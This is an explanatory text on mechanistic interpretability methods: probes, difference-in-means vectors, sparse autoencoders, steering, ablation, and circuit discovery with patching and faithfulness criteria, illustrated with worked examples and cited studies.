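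Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single state vector, provide a harder counterexample. Csordás and others (2024) trained small recurrent networks called GRUs to repeat a sequence of tokens, and found that some of them encode a token's position by magnitude. In a simplified example, the state after the tokens $a$ and $b$ might be $v_a + 0.1\,v_b$, where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the tokens' vectors. To identify the second token, the network first has to identify the large component and subtract it before reading the small one. Every position uses the same directions, so no fixed subspace belongs to the second token, and no single linear readout recovers it. This refutes the strong version even when features can have several dimensions, at least as a claim about neural networks in general. However, the evidence comes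 from small recurrent networks on a copying task, and transformers have less need for such a code because they keep a separate vector for every position.

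## How feature directions are found and tested

If features are directions, researchers still have to find them, because nothing in the weights of a model such as GPT-2 small marks which direction represents positive sentiment, for example. Linear probes and differences in means use labelled examples to find a direction for one chosen feature, while sparse autoencoders use unlabelled text to produce thousands of candidate directions at once. Any candidate then needs a causal test to show that the model uses it.

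*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used several methods to look for the same feature, sentiment. The researchers built short film reviews from a template with one slot for an adjective and one for a verb. Both words were positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and the model had to complete "This movie is". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and searched those activations for a sentiment direction.

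### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each coordinate of the activation. Its input is a set of activations $x$ with labels $y$, here 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and it estimates the probability that a text is positive as

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The resulting direction, $w / \lVert w \rVert$, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. Tigges and colleagues projected ordinary web text onto a direction they had learned from adjectives in GPT-2 small. Among the 0.1% of tokens with the highest projections and the 0.1% with the lowest, the sign of the projection matched GPT-4's sentiment classification 89% of the time.

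A probe will use anything that predicts the label, and one with enough capacity can simply memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on these labels. The labels mean nothing, so the second probe's accuracy indicates how much a probe can learn by itself. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure, called selectivity:

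$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for identifying parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

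*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" only one label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. This makes the task unlike language and possibly trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probe read from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe, and selectivity doesn't separate the two cleanly.

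Researchers now often design the shuffle to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish hidden states that led to success on a task from ones that led to failure. A probe could have done this by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the success rate for that position, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, where AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The average gap was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain the probes' performance.

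### Difference in means

A simpler method averages the activations on positive texts, averages those on negative texts, and subtracts:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

Suppose $P$ and $N$ are the sets of activations from positive and negative reviews, with means $(4, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. The difference between the means is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection onto $r$ is 4 for the positive mean and $-1$ for the negative mean.

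The calculation requires no training and few examples. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors this way for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs.

A stable vector can still represent more than the intended feature, because the difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets on average. If the positive reviews are also longer, $d$ will partly represent length, and collecting more reviews of the same kind won't correct this. Using pairs of texts that differ in a single word reduces the problem, because whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction.

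### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods so far need someone to choose the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to break activations into the features that make them up, on the assumption from the superposition hypothesis that there are many features and only a few are active at once. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

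The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one for each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by those strengths. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used SAEs with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Training minimises

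$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is the sparsity penalty, which can be the number of non-zero strengths or their sum, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The method produces a dictionary of unlabelled directions. To label a direction, researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate that direction most strongly and ask for a description.

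The dictionary depends on choices unrelated to the model under study. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, so a single "positive sentiment" feature might become separate features for praising films, food and people. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction could split this way. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to treat any dictionary as a complete list of features.

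*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and others, studies feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations for positive texts contain a direction $g$, and those for positive texts about films contain $g + s$. A dictionary with entries $g$ and $s$ needs two active features to rebuild the activation for a positive film review, at a penalty of $2\lambda$ if the penalty counts active features. A dictionary with entries $g$ and $g + s$ rebuilds it just as accurately with one, at a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "positive" feature $g$ doesn't activate on positive film reviews, so a detector of positive texts based on that feature would miss them.

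In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed absorption among several flaws that stop SAEs from recovering a model's true features, if such features exist. They also credited a variant called the Matryoshka SAE with substantial progress on absorption.

### Why the methods give different vectors

The cat-and-happy example explains much of the disagreement between difference in means and probes. In that example, the network writes "cat" along $(1, 0)$, but $(1, -0.75)$ reads it without interference from "happy". Suppose a researcher collects texts with and without cats, and happiness varies equally in both sets. Happiness then cancels out of the difference in means, which points along $(1, 0)$. A probe has to classify individual texts, where happiness is noise, so its weights move towards $(1, -0.75)$. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, although both methods worked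 as intended. If the texts with cats were also happier, the difference in means would also tilt towards the "happy" direction.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical relative of the probe that Braun's thesis also uses, puts the correction in a formula. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, its direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$ are the two means. It reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot within a class. When they vary equally in every direction, it agrees with the difference in means. An SAE has a vector of each kind for every feature, since the encoder detects the feature and the decoder writes it. Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder's vector as the feature's direction because the encoder's may include corrections for other signals. Even that vector can differ from a difference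 in means, because the SAE learned it from general text and under pressure to be sparse.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the sentiment directions given by the probe and the difference in means were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. Clustering the activations into two groups without labels gave a direction with a cosine of 0.83 to the difference in means and 0.73 to the direction from distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction for its effect on the output. Random directions scored at most 0.024. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all the methods had found noisy versions of one direction.

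The cosine similarities support that conclusion better than the measured effects do. In Pythia 1.4B, the team took real film-review phrases of opposite sentiment and swapped the component of their activations along each direction. Swapping along the direction trained for its effect on the output reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the difference in means and 16.8% for the probe.

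### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

With $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = -4$, the activation $(3, 1)$ becomes $(0.6, -2.2)$, and its projection onto $r$ falls from 2.6 to $-1.4$. Tigges and colleagues made this kind of change in the first layer with a prompt that began "I really enjoyed the movie". As they subtracted more of the sentiment direction, the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed largely coherent.

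Researchers often steer with an SAE feature by clamping it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value. The method computes the SAE's error $x - \hat{x}$, changes the strength of feature $f$ from $z_f$ to $\alpha$, decodes, and adds the error back. Everything else cancels, leaving

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping is therefore steering by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was.

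The best-known demonstration is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), where Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly released a public version that mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. The same year, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported that one SAE feature for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing anger vector, though results for a wedding vector were mixed.

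Successful steering is evidence that adding the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour on the prompts tested and at the strength used. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. Steering at ten times a feature's normal maximum gives later layers activations unlike any in training, so their response may not reflect ordinary processing. Intervening along a direction can also change behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. The evidence is stronger when $\alpha$ is smaller and stays within the range that real texts produce.

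### Directional ablation

Directional ablation asks the opposite question, whether the behaviour survives without the direction. It subtracts the activation's component along the unit vector $r$:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

For $x = (3, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection $r \cdot x$ is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting $2.6\,r = (1.56, 2.08)$ gives $x' = (1.44, -1.08)$. The new projection is $0.6 \times 1.44 - 0.8 \times 1.08 = 0$, and the part of $x$ at right angles to $r$ hasn't changed. Steering with $\alpha = -2.6$ would give the same result for this activation but not for others. For example, the activation $(1, 0)$ has a projection of 0.6, which the same steering would change to $-2$.

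A projection of zero is not necessarily neutral. In the example with the two means, positive reviews average 4 along $r$ and negative ones average $-1$, so the midpoint is 1.5. Ablation sets every review's projection to 0, which is closer to the negative mean. Replacing the component with its average over both sets avoids this bias.

Tigges and colleagues ablated sentiment directions at every token and layer of Pythia 2.8B, on film reviews that the model had classified correctly. The logit difference fell by 71%, and accuracy dropped from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. When the team ablated the sentiment directions only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

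*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant emotion. Removing it lowered sentiment accuracy by up to 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3 8B, while removing matched random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of three language models.

The random controls show that not every deletion of this size would do the damage. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the size of the drop in performance doesn't show whether the model needs the feature, because removing one direction rarely removes the information. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the feature and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as the activation $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a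 new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate and is unaffected if they read the second, though $y$ is still there in both cases.

Jiang tested this on small transformers and recurrent models trained on three artificial tasks, including tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After one ablation, a newly trained probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On a bracket-counting task, the ablation reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third but did not reduce the information a new probe could read.

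To remove the information itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the direction it finds, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing or it reaches a set limit. Removing the whole set of directions from the running model is a much better test of necessity, and it showed that the models depended heavily on information that had seemed unnecessary when only one direction was removed. On the odd-or-even task and a permutation-tracking task, removing single directions had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger sets reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

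This procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, and in a wider model it may reach its limit on the number of directions before removing all of it. In fine-tuned versions of Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, removing 256 directions reduced the probe to guessing in only 4 of 16 runs. Removing that many arbitrary directions can also harm the model, which is why the comparison with random directions matters.

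The sentiment result therefore shows that Pythia's classifications depended heavily on the component along those directions, but it doesn't establish that the component was necessary or that removing it erased all information about sentiment. Accuracy stayed 12 points above guessing, which suggests that some of that information, or another route to the answer, remained. Jiang's check requires training only one more probe, so it is practical to run with every ablation.

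### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

By 2025 researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs, mostly judging them by how well they reconstructed activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead compared them with simpler methods on two practical tasks, detecting a concept in new texts and steering a model towards it. The tests used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts with and without each concept. For steering, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table gives averages over the four layers.

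| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference in means were equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. This would make sense if a probe finds a direction for reading a feature, while a difference in means finds one closer to how the network writes it. Choosing SAE features with labelled data made them much better detectors but no better at steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than every method that changed activations.

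The detection scores need some caution. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the concepts were evidently easy to spot from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that their concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, so some of the SAEs' poor performance reflects bad labels.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets, using either raw activations or a small selection of SAE features. They tested the probes with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, because a small set of meaningful features might keep a probe from fitting noise in these conditions. To make the comparison fair, they used a validation set to choose the best method for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement in any of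 these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse than probes trained on raw activations.

Smith and colleagues found the same pattern when detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data. Linear probes on the model's original activations were nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set, and probes on about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new disguises. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new disguises than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority as a result.

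Peng, Movva and others defend SAEs in *Position* (2025), arguing that the negative results concern tasks where the concept is known beforehand, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. A probe can't do this because it needs labels. Smith and colleagues themselves used SAE features to notice formatting differences that made their harmful and harmless prompts too easy to tell apart. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose faults in datasets.

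Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering results. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, though they still did worse than prompting.

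Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so part of the improvement probably came from the tags being easier targets than the original labels. But SAEs had also mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well answers included the concept, which easier targets alone wouldn't explain. The original comparison therefore underrated SAE features with accurate labels. However, finding those features required labelled data, which a researcher can also use to compute a difference in means.

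### Predicting when steering will work

These averages hide large differences between behaviours and between prompts. In a thesis posted in February 2026, Braun looked for measurements that predict the differences. Each of the 36 datasets consisted of questions with two answers, one of which matched a behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Braun recorded the activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with each answer filled in, averaged the differences over 250 questions to get a steering vector, and tested it on 500 others. Braun measured success by the change in the logit difference between the answers. On some questions, steering shifted the model away from the answer that matched the behaviour.

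One predictor of how well steering worked was the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. Datasets with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. If two differences are $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, their mean is $(0.5, 0)$, which has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, so the steering vector misses most of what changed in either example.

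The other predictor was how well the two sets of activations separated along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|m_P - m_N|}{\sqrt{(s_P^2 + s_N^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_P$ and $m_N$ are the mean projections of the two sets, and $s_P$ and $s_N$ are their standard deviations. With means of 4 and $-1$, as in the film-review example, $d'$ is 5 if both standard deviations are 1, and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 5, $d'$ falls to 1 and the sets overlap a great deal. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ were also easier to steer.

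Both measures need only the activations used to build the vector, so a researcher can calculate them before steering. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it, and they come from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. Seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

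The texts that activate an SAE-like feature can be a poor guide to its effects. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both responded to the word "green" and directly favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The results differed because the two features connected to different later features. The first fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second fed features for hex codes, the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

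To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, the average was 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly favoured gave 0.446, and adding its downstream connections instead gave 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. Connections to later features therefore provide information about steering that the usual descriptions lack, but with only ten groups the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

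## What a circuit is and how one is found

As the example of the two "green" features suggests, a list of feature directions can't explain a behaviour by itself. Researchers also have to find which parts of the network are involved in it and how they pass information to each other. They usually present the answer as a circuit.

### The network as a graph

A computational graph has a node for each part of the network, and an edge from one node to another if the second uses the first one's output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write the graph as $G = (V, E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$. A circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out a coherent computation. The components of a transformer share the residual stream, so each one has an edge to every later component that reads the stream, not only to those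 in the next layer.

The usual graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the token input, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the logits. Each head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. If we number the layers from 0, a head in layer $l$ can read $1 + 13l$ earlier outputs through each input, which adds up to 870 over the twelve layers. With 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, that makes $36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$ edges. The MLPs add 1,014 and the logits 157. The total is 32,491, the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). With only one input per head, the total would be 11,611.

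The size of the graph depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) split each head into query, key, value and output nodes, which gave over 79,000 edges for Gemma 2 2B. Wang and colleagues used a separate node for each head at each token position, so their circuit specifies where in the sentence each head acts. A finer graph permits a more exact explanation but takes longer to search. Even the 32,491-edge graph has $2^{32491}$ possible sets of edges, so every practical method uses shortcuts to avoid testing them all.

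Nodes can be features instead of components. *Zoom In* defined circuits as features linked by weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their own definition, with attention heads as nodes, was coarser. The advantage of components is that the list of nodes is fixed in advance and is the same for every task. But a head or an MLP can carry many features at once, so knowing that an edge between two components matters doesn't show what information passes along it. A graph of features would show this if the feature dictionary is good. Attribution graphs use features as nodes and trace their influence for a single prompt.

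### Running only the circuit

Researchers test a circuit on a task, which Hanna and colleagues define as a set of paired prompts and a metric $M$. In their subject-verb task, a clean prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" should be followed by "is". The metric is the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean prompt's subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't.

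Deleting everything outside the circuit isn't an option, because the remaining parts still expect input from it. Researchers instead run the whole network on the clean prompt and overwrite whatever passes along the edges outside the circuit. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, and let $z'_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the corrupted prompt. The input to node $v$ is then

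$$\sum_{e = (u, v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

Here $z_u$ is node $u$'s output in the current run, which may itself depend on corrupted inputs. The current run is the normal clean run if the circuit contains every edge, and the corrupted run if it contains none.

Some studies use a looser test that keeps all the outgoing edges of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

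The corrupted prompt is only one source of replacement values. Suppose a head writes $(4, 1)$ when the next word should be "Mary" and $(4, -1)$ when it should be "John", and the two cases are equally common. The 4 signals that a name comes next, and the second number signals which name. On a "Mary" prompt, the three common kinds of ablation have these effects:

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
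|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $(0, 0)$ | Both signals | Nothing |
| Mean | $(4, 0)$ | Which name | That a name comes next |
| Resample, from a "John" prompt | $(4, -1)$ | "Mary", replaced by "John" | That a name comes next |

Zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, can do damage unrelated to the task, because later components may depend on a part of that output that is constant across prompts. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This average keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common. Every Mary-and-John prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have kept the signal that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed the same.

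Mean ablation also has a weakness, because it can insert a value that the component never produces, such as $(4, 0)$ for the head in the example. Resample ablation avoids this by using a value the component produces on a real prompt, but it also inserts evidence for a different answer, so the result depends on how the two prompts differ. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

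The choice of replacement activations can determine whether a search succeeds. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search algorithm on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from known programs. The algorithm recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs.

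### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching tests one component at a time. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, stores the activations, and then repeats one run with a single activation copied from the other. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and $-2$ on the corrupted one. If copying a head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference to 1, the head's effect is $1 - 3 = -2$.

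Noising a component means copying its value from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies its clean value into the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the answer. If both heads are needed, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising just one doesn't restore it.

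Either way, the result is the head's total effect, including everything later heads do with its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a particular connection, for example from head $h$ to the queries of a later head $r$. They first store the activations from both prompts. Next they rerun the clean prompt with the corrupted output of $h$, hold every other head at its clean output, and record the query that $r$ computes. Finally, they run the clean prompt again, replace only $r$'s query with the recorded one, and let everything after $r$ compute normally. Any change in the metric must have come through $r$'s queries.

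Wang and colleagues held only the heads fixed, so the path from $h$ to $r$ may run through MLPs. If MLPs are also nodes in the graph, patching the single edge from $h$ to $r$ excludes those paths. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input.

### Attribution patching and saturated gradients

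Testing every edge of GPT-2 small this way takes 32,491 runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient $\nabla_z M$, which lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation $z$ changes. If $z'$ is the corrupted activation,

$$M(z') - M(z) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \nabla_z M(z)$$

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes the metric changes linearly between the two activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges. The score for an edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in $u$'s output times the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input. Scoring all the edges takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training.

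The approximation fails under saturation, when the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation but the metric changes a lot further away. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two tokens, and the metric is the weight on the first, $M(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The weight is 0.998 on the clean prompt, where $z = 6$, and 0.119 on the corrupted prompt, where $z = -2$, so the true effect of patching is $-0.88$. But the gradient at $z = 6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$ and the component looks irrelevant.

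Integrated gradients, a method originally designed to score input features, averages the gradient along the line between the two activations. The average over the whole line gives the exact change in the metric:

$$M(z') - M(z) = (z' - z) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(z' + \alpha (z - z')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the average has to use a few points rather than the whole line. In the example, the gradients at $-0.4$, $1.2$, $2.8$, $4.4$ and $6$ average 0.097, which gives an estimate of $-0.78$, much closer to the true $-0.88$.

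Doing this separately for each component would be slow. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, written $t$ for the clean prompt and $t'$ for the corrupted one, and collect the gradients for all edges from the same few runs:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(t' + \frac{k}{m}(t - t')\Big)$$

They used $m = 5$ steps. Even with many steps, the score for a single edge is no longer exact, because the rest of the network also changes from step to step. The blended prompts also solve a problem with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. In the clean run this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and ordinary attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero.

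In a four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between the plain approximation's estimates and the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, for 14 combinations of model and task, and found that it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated head 4.11's effect on the name task by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The ranking was otherwise good, and its top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 that exact patching ranked highest.

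Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, not to nonlinearity in the patched component. They correct for this by adding the next term of the approximation, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta = z' - z$ and $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. In the attention example, one correction only moves the estimate from $-0.02$ to $-0.10$, because the curve's slope and curvature are both nearly zero at $z = 6$. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each gives $-0.92$.

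The measured results follow a similar pattern. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and five steps reduced it to 3.0%. Integrated gradients reached 3.3% with the same number of backward passes. In Pythia 410M, one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, but five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit should reproduce what the network does on the task. Let $F(C)$ be the average metric when only circuit $C$ runs, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

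$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

where a smaller gap is better. Gaps aren't comparable between tasks with different metrics, so Hanna and colleagues normalise the circuit's score:

$$f = \frac{F(\text{circuit}) - F(\text{corrupt})}{F(\text{clean}) - F(\text{corrupt})}$$

If the whole model scores 3 on clean prompts and $-2$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 2.5, then $f = 4.5/5 = 0.9$. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means it matches the whole model. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that lower the model's score.

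A faithful circuit can miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by OR, so that the model gets the answer right if either one works. $C_1$ alone performs as well as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful. But anyone who took $C_1$ for the whole explanation would wrongly predict that removing it breaks the model, because $C_2$ would still produce the right answer.

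They therefore require completeness: the circuit and the model should also behave alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ with $K$ removed. In the example, let $C = C_1$ and remove all of it. Nothing is left of the circuit, so it scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1. The difference is 1, the largest possible. The combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ passes, because removing any subset leaves the circuit and the model in the same state.

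The whole network would pass both tests, so a third criterion has to exclude unnecessary parts. Minimality requires that for every node $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Choosing $K$ is what makes this work for redundant parts. In $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one node of $C_1$ makes no difference as long as $C_2$ is intact. With $K = C_2$, the same removal lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the node belongs in the circuit.

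Nobody can test completeness on every subset of a realistically sized circuit, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and subsets from a greedy search for the largest difference. Their circuit for the name task did well on the random subsets and whole groups but badly on the subsets from the greedy search.

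### Automated search

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching experiments with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it removes incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures the KL divergence from the full model. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves it out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. On a task that requires completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found manually.

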